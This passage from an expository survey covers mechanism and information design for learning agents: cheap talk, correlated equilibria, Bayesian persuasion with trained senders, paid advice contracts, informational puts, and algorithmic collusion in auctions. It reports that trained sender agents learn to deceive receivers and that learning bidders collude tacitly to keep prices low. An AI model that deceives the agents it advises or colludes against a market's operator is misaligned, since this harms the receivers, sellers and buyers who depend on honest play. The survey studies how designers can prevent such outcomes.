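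An agent that breaks an agreement and exceeds the supply gets nothing, so many of these failures were probably mistakes, though Yao and colleagues don't fully separate mistakes from deliberate defection. A designer could reduce such mistakes by showing each agent the last accepted proposal when it buys, or by having a program carry out the agreement, as in Wyse and colleagues' board game. Flagship models might also keep better track of what they agreed, but the study didn't include any.

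### Talk in a social dilemma

Defection is dominant in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, so messages can help only if something else in the setting rewards cooperation, such as regular contact with the same neighbours.

In *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2026) simulated 2,500 agents on several kinds of network. Each agent either sends a cooperative signal or stays silent, then decides whether to cooperate based on its partner's signal. Agents tend to copy neighbours that earn more, but occasionally switch to a random strategy. Strategies that require more thought have a small amount deducted from their payoff.

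Cooperation rises and falls in a cycle. Agents that signal and cooperate only with other signallers can form clusters among defectors. Agents that cooperate with everyone then spread inside these clusters, because they don't lose payoff by checking signals. This allows silent agents to invade, which defect against signallers but cooperate with one another. Agents that always defect then exploit the silent agents, and the cycle begins again.

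Average cooperation was highest when agents switched strategies at random in about one update in a thousand. With much less random switching, the population stayed stuck in defection for long periods, while with much more, the clusters broke up before they could grow. Every signal arrived intact, so these results don't show what happens when messages are unreliable.

The benefit also depends on which agents interact. It appeared on networks where each agent had about four neighbours. When everyone interacted with everyone, cooperation barely rose, and on networks with a few highly connected agents, random switching reduced cooperation. A strong temptation to defect or a large penalty for thinking also removed the benefit.

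### When the designer wants to prevent agreement

A market designer may not want sellers to cooperate. None of the experiments above involved competing sellers, but the repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how a message channel could help sellers keep prices high.

Suppose two sellers each choose between a high price (cooperation) and a low price (defection), and value a payoff in the next round at 0.9 times the same payoff now. A seller can always charge the low price, or it can play grim trigger, charging the high price until its rival undercuts it and the low price from then on. If its rival plays grim trigger, the seller gets −10 from grim trigger and −18 from always charging the low price. If its rival always charges the low price, the seller gets −21 from grim trigger and −20 from always charging the low price. The seller therefore plays grim trigger if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine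 chance that its rival will too. A message such as "I'll keep my price high if you do" only has to raise the seller's estimate of that chance above one in nine. If sellers valued the next round at 0.6 instead, the threshold would be two thirds.

Aumann's objection applies here too, because a seller that plans to undercut its rival also wants that rival to charge a high price. But when cooperation could be an equilibrium, the students in Charness's experiment usually believed messages of this kind, and they were usually right to believe them. A market designer therefore can't count on sellers to distrust each other.

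Closing the channel would make it harder for sellers to agree on high prices. But high prices would still be an equilibrium, and pricing algorithms may reach them without any messages. Agents can also communicate through other actions. Cao and colleagues found signs that their prosocial agents were slowly learning to share information through their proposals.

Preventing agents from exchanging messages can also do harm if they have legitimate reasons to coordinate. Without communication, the language models in the most competitive resource game exceeded the supply in almost four out of five rounds. A designer could let sellers exchange messages about stock and delivery dates but not prices, though a seller that can name any delivery date could use the date to suggest a price.

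## Signals the designer sends to the agents

A designer can also influence agents by sending them messages. She leaves the payoffs unchanged and chooses what to tell each agent before it acts. This can work if she knows something the agents don't, even if it is only the result of a random draw.

### Private recommendations in Chicken

In this version of Chicken, two drivers again choose whether to swerve or go straight.

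| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In two of the equilibria, one driver swerves and gets 2 while the other goes straight and gets 7. In the third, each driver swerves with probability 2/3 and gets about 4.67 on average.

Now the designer draws one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and privately tells each driver its own part. If one driver obeys, the other should too:

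- A driver that hears "straight" knows that the other heard "swerve". Going straight earns 7 and swerving earns 6.
- A driver that hears "swerve" thinks the other is equally likely to have heard either word. Swerving earns (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average and going straight earns (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5.

Each driver gets (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5 on average. The designer could raise this to 5.25 by drawing joint swerving half the time and each of the other two outcomes a quarter of the time. She can't raise it further by drawing joint swerving more often, because a driver that hears "swerve" would then earn more by going straight.

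The recommendations have to be private. If both drivers knew that both had heard "swerve", each would gain by going straight.

This is a correlated equilibrium, an idea introduced in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Aumann, 1974). It still holds when learning agents experiment to some extent. If each driver picks an action at random in 10% of rounds, the other still does best to follow whichever recommendation it receives. But the original equilibria also remain. If one driver always goes straight and the other always swerves, neither gains by starting to follow the recommendations, so private recommendations achieve only partial implementation.

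### How far a signal can push

In Chicken, the designer's only advantage is her private draw. In Bayesian persuasion, which Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011, the sender also learns a fact that the receiver needs. Before learning it, the sender commits to a rule for what to reveal.

*Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a standard example in which a professor writes recommendation letters for students, one third of whom are strong. An employer gains 1 by hiring a strong student, loses 1 by hiring a weak one, and gets 0 by not hiring. The professor gains 1 from every hire. The table shows the average payoffs per student when the employer responds in its own interest.

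| Professor's rule | Professor | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Write no letters, or recommend everyone | 0 | 0 |
| Recommend only strong students | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Recommend strong students and 45% of weak ones | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| Recommend strong students and 50% of weak ones | 0.67 | 0 |

Under the last rule, exactly half of the recommended students are strong. The employer gains nothing by hiring them, so the professor must rely on the employer to hire when indifferent. If the professor recommends slightly fewer weak students, the employer gains by hiring.

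The limit comes from an obedience constraint. Let $P(s)$ be the probability of state $s$, $\varphi(a\mid s)$ the probability that the sender recommends action $a$ in that state, and $u(s,a)$ the receiver's payoff. The receiver follows a recommendation of $a$ if, for every other action $a'$,

$$\sum_s P(s)\,\varphi(a\mid s)\,[u(s,a)-u(s,a')]\ge 0.$$

If the professor recommends a share $x$ of the weak students, the condition for hiring is $\tfrac13-\tfrac23x\ge0$, so $x$ can't exceed 1/2. If only 10% of students were strong, the professor could get at most 20% hired, because at least half of those recommended would have to be strong.

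The sender doesn't need more signals than the receiver has actions. If two signals lead to the same action, merging them changes nothing.

This commitment distinguishes persuasion from the cheap talk described earlier. Without it, the professor would recommend every student and the employer would ignore the letters, so the professor gains by giving up the freedom to exaggerate.

### Training a sender against a learning receiver

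In the textbook model, the employer knows the professor's rule and responds to it at once. An employer that learns has to discover from its own hires what a recommendation is worth, while the professor may be changing the rule. The signals also directly affect the employer's decisions, so each change in the rule immediately changes the experience both agents learn from. As with cheap talk, the agents may end up not using the channel.

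Lin and colleagues study this in a game with many moves, where the sender sees the full state and the receiver sees only part of it. Under ordinary policy-gradient training, the sender makes a signal more likely if high rewards tend to follow it. Their signalling gradient adds a term for the receiver's response:

$$\nabla_\eta V\propto\mathbb{E}\Big[W(s,a)\big(\nabla_\eta\log\varphi_\eta(\sigma\mid s,o)+\nabla_\eta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid o,\sigma)\big)\Big].$$

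Here $V$ is the sender's expected long-run reward, and $W(s,a)$ is that reward when the receiver takes action $a$ in state $s$. The sender chooses signal $\sigma$ by a rule $\varphi$ with parameters $\eta$, and the receiver responds to the signal and its own observation $o$ by a policy $\pi$. The first term in the inner brackets is the ordinary one, and the second measures how a small change in the signal would change the receiver's action.

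Lin and colleagues argue that the ordinary method is biased without the second term. This claim seems too strong, because if the receiver's policy is fixed, the average reward after each signal already reflects how the receiver responds. The second term may still help by giving the sender more direct information about that response. The term doesn't predict how the receiver will learn from new signals, which Lin and colleagues leave for future work.

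Lin and colleagues also change the obedience constraint. When each signal names an action, the receiver tends either to follow the sender completely or to ignore it, and a few bad recommendations during training can make it stop trusting the sender. They therefore let signals describe the state instead. Their extended constraint requires that, after each signal, the receiver does at least as well with its usual response to that signal as with its usual response to any other. Training penalises the sender for violating this constraint. The sender's best rule is the same as under the original constraint.

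A receiver that ignores every signal also satisfies the extended constraint, because its response never changes. The constraint therefore doesn't rule out the equilibrium without communication, but it may help agents learn a better one.

In the letter experiment, the agents reached different outcomes depending on the training method:

- Without the constraint, the letters carried no useful information and the employer hired nobody, with or without the signalling gradient.
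- With the constraint, both kinds of gradient led to the outcome that is best for the professor.
- DIAL, a method for cooperative agents that passes the receiver's errors back to the sender, led to honest letters.

In the second experiment, the receiver searched small grids for green apples but could see only its own position. The sender could see every apple and wanted the receiver to reach the red ones. Lin and colleagues report that the signalling gradient was essential here. The sender earned less reward when the receiver could see more.

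### Charging for advice

A sender can also ask the receiver to pay. In Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives*, the sender commits to recommending the receiver's best action with probability $p$ and its own favourite otherwise. Let $V_{RR}$ and $V_{RS}$ be the receiver's rewards from always following the first or the second kind of advice, and $U_R^0$ its reward without advice. The receiver gains by listening if $p$ is at least

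$$p_{\min}=\frac{U_R^0-V_{RS}}{V_{RR}-V_{RS}}.$$

In the letter example, these rewards are 1/3, −1/3 and 0, so $p_{\min}$ is 1/2. This is the same rule as recommending half of the weak students, because both kinds of advice favour hiring strong ones.

With a contract, the receiver also gives the sender a share $c$ of its reward. If the receiver refuses, it gets no advice. The share gives the sender a stake in the receiver's success, and above a certain threshold, the sender does best by being fully honest. In the letter example, the threshold is 100%, so a contract can't improve the advice. Without contracts, the learning agents in the experiment averaged 0.54 for the professor and 0.06 for the employer. With contracts, they averaged 0.55 and 0.02.

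Contracts mattered more on a 10-by-10 grid with apples and diamonds. The receiver wanted only apples. The sender wanted only apples in one version, both equally in another, and only diamonds in a third. The table shows average rewards per episode, which appear to include a fixed penalty of about 21 for the receiver's moves.

| Receiver's view | Sender wants | Free advice: sender | Free advice: receiver | With contracts: sender | With contracts: receiver |
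|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Apples | 53.7 | 53.7 | 78.5 | 6.3 |
| | Both | 49.5 | 33.2 | 69.3 | 5.5 |
| | Diamonds | 47.7 | −6.3 | 34.8 | −3.4 |
| Wide | Apples | 53.7 | 53.7 | 81.0 | 20.1 |
| | Both | 32.2 | 46.6 | 56.7 | 20.8 |
| | Diamonds | −3.4 | 35.3 | 6.5 | 20.2 |

Without advice, the receiver averaged −20.8 with the narrow view and 11.7 with the wide one. The receiver with the narrow view therefore gained even when it followed advice that served only the sender.

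Payments sometimes improved the advice. When the sender wanted both objects and the receiver had a narrow view, contracts raised the average number of apples collected from 53 to 59 and cut the average number of diamonds from 45 to 23. But contracts lowered the combined reward in all 12 settings that Sreenivas and Larson tested, although some differences were small. A payment between the agents can't lower the total by itself, so the agents must have collected less of what they wanted. One likely reason is that the receiver sometimes refused a contract and then had to search without help.

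When both agents wanted only apples, the sender already had an interest in giving free advice, so the contract mainly let it take most of the receiver's reward. A receiver with a better search method of its own kept more, averaging 24.9 instead of 6.3 with the narrow view.

A designer who controls both payments and information may also do better by withholding some information. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, finds that better monitoring gives the designer more options, but disclosing everything it reveals is not necessarily optimal, because how the designer uses information can change agents' incentives.

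### Silence backed by a promise of news

*Informational Puts* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui, 2024) uses signals to remove bad equilibria from coordination games with many agents. Each agent chooses between two actions and gains more from the designer's preferred action when more of the others take it. Agents can revise their choices only at random moments, and they don't know the true state of the world. The preferred action is dominant in at least one possible state.

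The investment game can show how this works. Let $A$ be the share of agents that invest, and $\mu$ the probability that demand is strong, in which case investing earns 2 extra. Investing then beats staying out by

$$3A-1+2\mu$$

on average. If $\mu$ is 0.48 and nobody else invests, an investor loses 0.04, so everyone staying out is an equilibrium. If $\mu$ is above 0.5, investing is dominant.

The designer promises to stay silent as long as agents invest whenever they get the chance to revise. If investment falls behind, she will release a public signal that raises the agents' belief $\mu$ to 0.51 with probability 8/9 and lowers it to 0.24 with probability 1/9. These beliefs average 0.48, as they must if agents interpret the signal correctly.

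Consider an agent that can revise its choice while everyone else is staying out. It expects the signal almost immediately:

- After good news, investing is dominant, so the others will invest as they get the chance. On average, half of them will be investing while this agent is locked into its choice, if it gives future payoffs full weight. Investing gains it 1.5 − 1 + 1.02 = 1.52.
- After bad news, the worst case is that nobody else ever invests, and the agent loses 0.52.

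The average gain is about 1.29, so the agent invests even though nobody else has yet. Every other agent can reason the same way. Everyone staying out is no longer an equilibrium, and the designer never has to release the signal.

If $\mu$ is 0.46, a small piece of good news can't raise it above 0.5, but it can raise it to 0.49. At 0.49, agents would invest because of the next promised signal, and this is enough to make them invest at 0.46 too. The designer can repeat this argument from lower starting points, using smaller steps as $\mu$ falls. In this example, it works for any $\mu$ above zero.

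Koh and colleagues call this an informational put, after the financial contract that insures an investor against a fall in price. It resembles the promised payments that get agents to invest jointly but never have to be paid, except that the designer needs no money.

This works only if agents anticipate the signals. Suppose $\mu$ starts at 0.3 and agents invest only after news has made investing dominant. Since beliefs must average 0.3, the designer can raise them to 0.5 at most 60% of the time. Agents that foresee the whole chain invest every time. Trial-and-error learners that have settled on staying out don't respond to a promise of future news, so the 60% limit is more relevant to them.

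Bad news must also leave open the possibility that demand is strong. A signal that sometimes proved demand was weak would make good news more likely, but after such proof no further signal could change agents' minds. The designer would therefore not want to risk sending it if agents stopped investing. If bad news is inconclusive, she can use the same method again after a bad result, so she is willing to carry out her promise.

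If agents are so pessimistic that they would stay out even if everyone else invested as soon as possible, the designer has to release information immediately instead of staying silent. This information must have the highest possible chance of lifting agents' beliefs just above the level at which they would still stay out. Waiting makes this harder because more agents leave in the meantime.

Koh and colleagues' result also requires agents to revise their actions at different times. If they could all revise at once, the promise of later news would not stop them from abandoning investment together. With a finite number of agents, chance delays sometimes trigger a signal even when everyone is trying to invest. The bound on the gap between the best and worst equilibria then shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/9}$, where $N$ is the number of agents, so halving it takes 512 times as many agents.

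### Keeping to the rule and reading it correctly

The designer of an informational put doesn't have to commit to future signals, but the professor has to keep to a rule that is tempting to break. A reputation could provide the commitment if the professor deals with many employers and they share their experience. However, an employer would need around 400 hires to tell with reasonable confidence whether the professor recommends 45% or 55% of weak students, because the share of recommended students who are strong only falls from about 53% to about 48%.

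In Sreenivas and Larson's model, the sender can't depart from the announced value of $p$. Lin and colleagues drop the commitment assumption, but they train the sender with a penalty for breaking the obedience constraint. Whoever trains the sender therefore restrains it in some of the ways commitment would have. The training also needs access to the receiver's policy, which a designer may have in a simulator but not on a platform for other people's agents.

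Receivers also need to know what a signal means. Separately trained pairs can settle on opposite codes, as in the earlier two-symbol example, and they did so in the letter experiment.

Even when the sender and receiver agree on what a signal means, a small disagreement about prior probabilities can make it fail if it was designed to leave the receiver barely willing to act. Suppose the employer thinks that 30% of students are strong instead of one third. If the professor recommends all the strong students and half of the weak ones, the employer believes that only 46% of recommended students are strong, and hires nobody. Recommending 40% of the weak students would be safe, and would reduce the professor's average payoff only from 0.67 to 0.60.

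The theory usually avoids such disagreements by assuming a common prior, meaning that agents' beliefs differ only because they have different information. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) shows that if agents share a prior and it is common knowledge that they all maximise expected payoffs, their play forms a correlated equilibrium. Separately trained agents may not share a prior.

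### Who benefits from persuasion

The obedience constraint guarantees only that receivers do no worse than if they ignored the signal. In the letter example, the total payoff is 2/3 per student under both honest letters and the professor's best rule. The professor and the employer share it equally under honest letters, but the employer gets nothing under the professor's best rule. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that senders typically learn to deceive and that the receiver is at a disadvantage.

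A designer who trains the sender can change this by having it maximise the sum of both rewards, or by requiring advice to benefit the receiver by some minimum amount. In the letter experiment, a larger minimum made the professor more honest.

Receivers can also defend themselves. A patient employer might refuse to hire anyone until the letters become more informative, although it would lose some good hires in the meantime. It could also gather its own information, for instance by interviewing students. If it could earn 0.1 per student from its own interviews, the minimum $p$ in Sreenivas and Larson's formula would rise from 0.5 to 0.65, and the professor could recommend at most 35% of weak students.

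## Auction pricing and feedback for bidding algorithms

The signals in the previous section reach agents before they act. An auctioneer can also choose what the winner pays and what bidders find out after the auction. When bidders learn, these two choices determine the payoffs a bidder receives and which payoffs it can work out for bids it never made.

Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, compared first-price and second-price auctions. The highest bidder wins in both, and pays its own bid in a first-price auction or the second-highest bid in a second-price auction. Standard theory predicts almost the same revenue from both in their setting, but simple learning algorithms paid about four times as much in the second-price auction.

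### Two bidders with the same value

Two Q-learning agents bid in many successive auctions for an item worth 1 to each of them. They can bid 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 0.95. The winner gets 1 minus the price, the loser gets 0, and a random draw breaks ties. After each auction, each agent updates only its estimate of the value of the bid it made. It moves that estimate 5% of the way towards the payoff it received plus $\gamma$ times its highest current estimate, where $\gamma=0.99$ is the weight it puts on the future. The estimates start too high, which makes each agent try every bid early on. Apart from these estimates, the agents have no memory of past auctions, and they never see each other's bids.

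In a single second-price auction, bidding 0.95 is dominant, because the bid affects only whether an agent wins and winning is always profitable. Both agents bidding 0.95 is the only equilibrium. A single first-price auction has two equilibria without randomisation: both agents bid 0.90, or both bid 0.95.

Banchio and Skrzypacz ran each format 1,000 times for a million auctions. The second-price agents settled on bids of 0.95. The first-price agents settled on equal bids that varied widely from run to run, and average revenue was 0.24.

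Bidders who keep prices low without an agreement are engaged in what economists call tacit collusion. Economists usually explain it by assuming that patient bidders play a form of grim trigger. For this auction, Banchio and Skrzypacz calculate that the threat of retaliation can keep both agents at the lowest bid if $\gamma$ is at least 0.49 in the first-price format and 0.51 in the second-price format. If the agents take turns to win, the thresholds are about 0.6 in the first-price format and 0.03 in the second-price format. The second-price threshold is so low because the agent whose turn it is can bid 0.95 to deter the other and still pay only 0.05. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect much more collusion in first-price auctions. It also relies on threats that these agents cannot carry out, because they have no memory.

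### How the bids fall back

Suppose both first-price agents bid 0.20. Each wins half the time and averages 0.40. The cycle then runs as follows:

1. One agent experiments with 0.25, wins every time and gets 0.75, so it switches to that bid.
2. The other agent now always loses at 0.20. Its estimate for that bid falls, and it starts trying others.
3. If it settles on 0.25 too, each agent wins half the time again, but averages only 0.375.
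4. The first agent's estimate for 0.20 still dates from when that bid earned 0.40 on average. Once its estimate for 0.25 has fallen far enough, it goes back to 0.20.
5. If the other agent tries a lower bid at about the same time, they can coordinate on 0.20 again, or on something nearby.

The payment rule matters most when the bids are far apart. Suppose one agent bids 0.60 and the other 0.20. In a first-price auction, the winner gets 0.40 but could get 0.75 by bidding 0.25, so it has a reason to lower its bid. In a second-price auction, it gets 0.80 with any bid above 0.20, so it has no reason to change its bid. The loser has to bid above 0.60 to win outright, and repeated moves of this kind raise both agents' bids to 0.95.

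The low bids don't depend on the agents stopping their experiments too early. When Banchio and Skrzypacz kept the rate of experimentation constant for 100 million auctions, the first-price agents continued to move between low bids. They also tested three other explanations for the gap:

- **A dominant bid may be easier to learn.** If the winner pays mostly the second-highest bid and partly its own, no bid is dominant. The agents still reached competitive bids when the weight on the winner's own bid was small, and did so less often as it grew.
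- **Good experiments may be rarer in first-price auctions.** When both agents bid 0.20, any higher bid is an improvement in a second-price auction, but only bids from 0.25 to 0.55 are in a first-price auction. Limiting experiments to neighbouring bids removed most of this difference and barely changed the results.
- **Second-price agents may never find the low bids.** When both formats started at 0.40 and the agents experimented enough, the second-price bids rose to 0.95 and the first-price bids stayed low.

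In a final test, they made the agents favour low bids when experimenting, and second-price bids then tended to end up below 0.95 too. This fits their account but is weaker evidence than the other tests, since favouring low bids would probably lower bids whatever caused the original gap.

Adding a third agent made low bids less common, but they returned when $\gamma$ rose to 0.999. When the third bidder instead bid at random, the two learners mostly bid 0.60 or 0.65, above the 0.50 that would have maximised their joint profit. A minimum price of 0.20 eliminated bids below it but did not raise the others by a similar amount.

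### Telling bidders what would have won

An auctioneer can keep the first-price rule and still get competitive bids by telling each agent the lowest bid that would have won. With two bidders, this is essentially the rival's bid. An agent can then calculate the payoff $R(b)$ that every possible bid would have earned, and update all its estimates at once, with the same step size $\alpha=0.05$:

$$Q(b)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(b)+\alpha\big[R(b)+\gamma\max_{b'}Q(b')\big]\quad\text{for every } b.$$

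This breaks the cycle at step 4. When both agents have moved to 0.25, each can calculate that 0.20 would now lose, so it lowers its estimate for 0.20. Each can also calculate that 0.30 would have earned 0.70. The agents therefore keep outbidding each other by one increment until their bids are close to 0.95. Bids sometimes drop when both agents experiment at once, but they soon climb back. Across 500 simulations, revenue was close to the one-shot equilibrium level.

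The feedback works by letting agents measure their regret. If two agents both bid 0.20, each adds an average of 0.35 to its regret per auction, because bidding 0.25 would have earned 0.75 instead of 0.40. A no-regret learner could not keep bidding 0.20 indefinitely, but a Q-learner without feedback cannot directly measure how much more the higher bid would have earned.

Google began to provide this information in 2019, when it moved its Ad Manager auctions for display advertising from second-price to first-price. Banchio and Skrzypacz think this closely matches their results. The change shows that the remedy is practical, but not that the feedback raised Google's revenue, because the payment rule changed at the same time. They point out that the information also helps any first-price bidder estimate how likely each bid is to win.

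The auctioneer can't make bidders use the feedback in this way, and bidders with memory could use it to collude. When two agents both bid 0.20, each loses half the auctions by chance, so an agent can't tell from a loss alone whether its rival has raised its bid. An agent that is told the lowest winning bid can tell, and could respond by punishing the rival.

Banchio and Skrzypacz's *Market Design for AI Algorithms* describes work by Banchio and Mantegazza on how little an auctioneer can reveal and still guarantee competition. For mechanisms in which honest bidding is a dominant strategy, and for a class of algorithms that includes these Q-learners, each bidder needs to see only the menu of outcomes it could have had with other bids. But in a second-price auction with two bidders, that menu includes the price of winning, which is the rival's bid, so even this minimum reveals what a colluding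 bidder would want to know.

### When showing bids costs the auctioneer

Decarolis, Rovigatti and colleagues found in *Artificial Intelligence & Data Obfuscation* that an auctioneer earned more by hiding bids. They simulated the generalised second-price auction that search engines use to sell advertising. Three advertisers value a click at 3, 2 and 1, and compete for two positions, one that brings five clicks and one that brings two. The highest bidder gets the better position and the second-highest gets the other. For each click, each of these two pays the bid of the advertiser ranked just below it. In the equilibrium that economists usually take as the competitive benchmark, the auctioneer earns 10.

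When the auctioneer published all bids, the Q-learning advertisers updated their value estimates for every possible bid after each auction and remembered everyone's previous bids. Revenue averaged 7.20. When the auctioneer published nothing, the advertisers updated only the estimate for the bid they had made and remembered nothing, and revenue averaged 8.76, 22% higher.

| Bids each advertiser updates | What it remembers | Weight on the future | Revenue |
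|---|---|---|---|
| All | Everyone's last bids | High | 7.20 |
| Its own only | The last price it paid | High | 7.87 |
| All | Everyone's last bids | None | 8.57 |
| All | Nothing | High | 8.65 |
| Its own only | Nothing | High | 8.76 |

The fourth and fifth rows show that the kind of feedback Banchio and Skrzypacz studied had almost no effect on revenue here by itself. Revenue fell sharply only when advertisers with this feedback also had memory and cared about the future.

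The two studies are therefore consistent. Both concern much the same information, rivals' bids, but they differ in the payment rule and in how bidders use that information. In a first-price auction without feedback, winners have a reason to lower their bids, and out-of-date estimates help them settle on low bids. Feedback corrects those estimates. In the search auction, an advertiser doesn't pay its own bid, so there is much less for feedback to correct, while memory lets advertisers respond to one another. Before copying Google, an auctioneer would most need to know what happens in a first-price auction where bidders have both feedback and memory, which neither study tested.

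Memory affected revenue mainly through the middle advertiser, whose bid sets the price of the top position. The lowest advertiser earns nothing with any losing bid, so it picks roughly at random among the bids it can see would have lost. If the middle advertiser bids 1.2, the lowest bids between 0.2 and 1.0, and the middle advertiser pays 0.6 per click on average. If the middle advertiser bids 1.6, the range extends to 1.4 and its average price would rise to 0.8. When Decarolis and colleagues forced the middle advertiser's bid up from 1.2 to 1.6, the lowest advertiser raised its bid too, and within a few auctions all three had returned to their earlier bids. Without feedback, the lowest advertiser had learned from occasionally losing money not to bid above its own value of 1, so the middle advertiser could bid 1.4 or 1.6 without paying more.

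Decarolis and colleagues consider the fourth row unrealistic, because they see no reason for an advertiser to ignore past bids it can see. An advertiser might ignore them to learn faster, however. With 15 possible bids, an advertiser that remembers all three previous bids must learn 50,625 estimates instead of 15. The simulations with memory ran for up to 15 million auctions, compared with 1 million for those without. At 10,000 auctions a day, that is about four years instead of 100 days. But revenue began to fall well before the end, and a firm could train its algorithm in a simulator first.

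The auctioneer also lost revenue under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, even though honest bidding is a dominant strategy there. The rule charges each advertiser for the value the others lose because it takes part. Honest bidding would bring in revenue of 10, but the learners brought in 6.02 when they could see bids and 8.30 when they couldn't. An advertiser can often change its bid without changing its payoff, so it may have little to gain from learning the dominant bid exactly.

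Google keeps rivals' bids private in its search auctions. Decarolis and colleagues report that since 2020 it has also told advertisers less about which searches triggered their ads, citing privacy. In these simulations, an auctioneer gains by revealing bids in first-price display auctions and by hiding them in search auctions, where hiding them cut the top advertiser's payoff from 9.0 to 7.5. Google's policies therefore fit its financial interest in both cases. This doesn't establish its motive, but it shows that the party choosing the feedback has a stake in the outcome.

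### Which settings matter most

Each of these studies starts from a standard set-up and changes a few settings at a time, so a result could depend on the settings that stayed fixed. Rawat (*Algorithmic Collusion in Auctions*, 2025) instead varied many settings at random across three experiments of 500 trials each, with up to 100,000 auctions per trial. These included the payment rule, the number of bidders, the minimum price, how much bidders valued the future, and how they experimented and updated their estimates.

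The item was worth 1 to everyone in the first experiment. In the other two, each bidder received a new private signal $s_i$ before every auction, and its value was

$$v_i=(1-0.5\,\eta)\,s_i+0.5\,\eta\,\bar s_{-i},$$

where $\bar s_{-i}$ is the average of the other bidders' signals. If $\eta$ is 0, only a bidder's own signal matters, while if $\eta$ is 1, the others' signals count for half.

First-price auctions brought in less revenue whether values were fixed or varied, and also when Rawat replaced Q-learning with bandit algorithms, which estimate what each bid earns and deliberately try bids whose payoffs are still uncertain. Collusion was more likely with fewer bidders and longer runs, and when bidders updated their estimate only for the bid they had made. It was also more likely under Boltzmann exploration, which chooses bids at random but favours those with higher estimates, than when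 bidders usually chose the bid with the highest estimate and occasionally picked any bid at random.

Switching to second-price auctions helped the seller most when there were few bidders, when they gave more weight to future rewards, and when they updated their estimates only for the bids they had placed. The last result supports Banchio and Skrzypacz's explanation, because feedback removes out-of-date estimates.

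Rawat also found that a high minimum price can offset collusion. A minimum of 0.20 had only a weak effect in the original simulations, but this is compatible with Rawat's finding, since many bids were already above that level. A high minimum is safest when the seller knows what the item is worth, because it can prevent a sale if values vary.

### Longer memory and the choice of equilibrium

Agents with memory can condition their bids on past behaviour, which can make low bids an equilibrium. Suppose two first-price bidders see each other's bids and plan to bid 0.20, but to bid 0.95 in the next auction if either deviates. An agent that outbids the other gains 0.35 now, but gets 0.025 instead of 0.40 in the next auction, a loss of 0.375. At $\gamma=0.99$ the discounted loss exceeds the gain, so remembering a single auction is enough to sustain the low bids. Bidding 0.95 every time is also still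 an equilibrium.

Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, analyse which equilibrium a different kind of learner reaches. Each agent holds a belief about how the others play and responds almost optimally to it. After a long period of play, it may test the belief against what it observed. If the belief fails, the agent draws a new one at random. If the belief passes, the agent usually keeps it, but still draws a new one with probability

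$$\xi^{f(V)},$$

where $V$ is the total payoff it expects, $f$ is an increasing function and $\xi$ is a number between 0 and 1. Agents that are doing well therefore explore less.

Suppose $f(V)=V$ and one equilibrium gives two agents values of 1 and 3, while another gives them 2 each. At $\xi=0.1$, the agents in the first equilibrium explore with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001, while those in the second each explore with probability 0.01. Exploration therefore disturbs the first equilibrium about five times as often as the second. At $\xi=0.01$, it does so about 50 times as often. As $\xi$ approaches zero, the agents spend almost all their time in approximate equilibria where the worst-off agent does as well as possible.

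Longer memory can't reduce what the worst-off agent expects to get in the selected equilibria. An agent that remembers three rounds can ignore the oldest, so every equilibrium with two-round memory is still available. The longer memory may add better ones, such as plans with longer punishments.

Wang and Wu apply this to firms that choose how much to produce, where the price falls as total output rises. They assume that the firms are patient, remember enough rounds and observe one another's output accurately. With suitable learning settings, every firm earns more in any outcome that survives in the long run than the lowest profit any firm makes under competition. If the firms are identical, their profits can come arbitrarily close to the best they could achieve by all producing the same amount. Competition in every round is still an equilibrium, but the learners don't stay in it.

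This result doesn't explain the low bids in the original auctions, where the Q-learners had no memory and no equilibrium they could reach by punishing each other. It is closer to the search auctions, where memory also reduced revenue. But the theorem about collusion covers output choices, not auctions, and requires agents to know the payoffs and coordinate when they test their beliefs. The number of histories also grows quickly. Two bidders with 19 possible bids each can produce 361 pairs of bids in one auction and more than 130,000 sequences of pairs in two. Because the result describes what happens as exploration becomes very rare, agents could also take a long time to leave a competitive equilibrium.

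An auctioneer could make collusion harder by publishing less detailed or delayed information, because the firms' punishments work only if deviations are visible. In a first-price auction, however, this could also bring back the out-of-date estimates that feedback was meant to correct.

### How closely these learners resemble real bidders

Companies that bid for online advertising face changing values and many rivals, and they may use more sophisticated algorithms than the ones tested. A better algorithm could disrupt the first-price cycle, because bidding 0.25 against a rival that stays at 0.20 earns almost twice as much as matching the rival's bid. Banchio and Skrzypacz name differences between the bidders' values or algorithms as the most interesting open question. They tested values of 1 and 0.83, and first-price bids stayed low, but both bidders used the same algorithm, which may be realistic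 when many advertisers rely on one provider's bidding tool.

Studies of other algorithms partly support these results. Rawat's bandit learners also bid less in first-price auctions. Banchio and Skrzypacz report that an earlier version of the search-auction study also tested neural-network bidders, and that more detailed information reduced the auctioneer's revenue with them too. However, no-regret learners should not get stuck in the simplest form of the problem, in which both bidders keep making the same low bid.

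Most of the available field evidence comes from sellers' prices. Rawat reports that German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms raised their margins by 9% in competitive markets and by up to 28% in markets with only two stations. On Amazon, algorithmic pricing lowered prices on average, although sellers regularly raised them at night to encourage others to follow. These studies show that algorithms can affect competition outside simulations. However, the software may not have learned by trial and error, and none of the studies varied an auction's payment rule or feedback.

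Most auction data are private, as Rawat notes, so the platforms are best placed to run that test. An advertising exchange could give feedback in randomly chosen markets and withhold it in the others. It would need to separate the markets by bidder as well as by auction, because an algorithm could carry what it learned from feedback in one market into another.

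## Rules for ties

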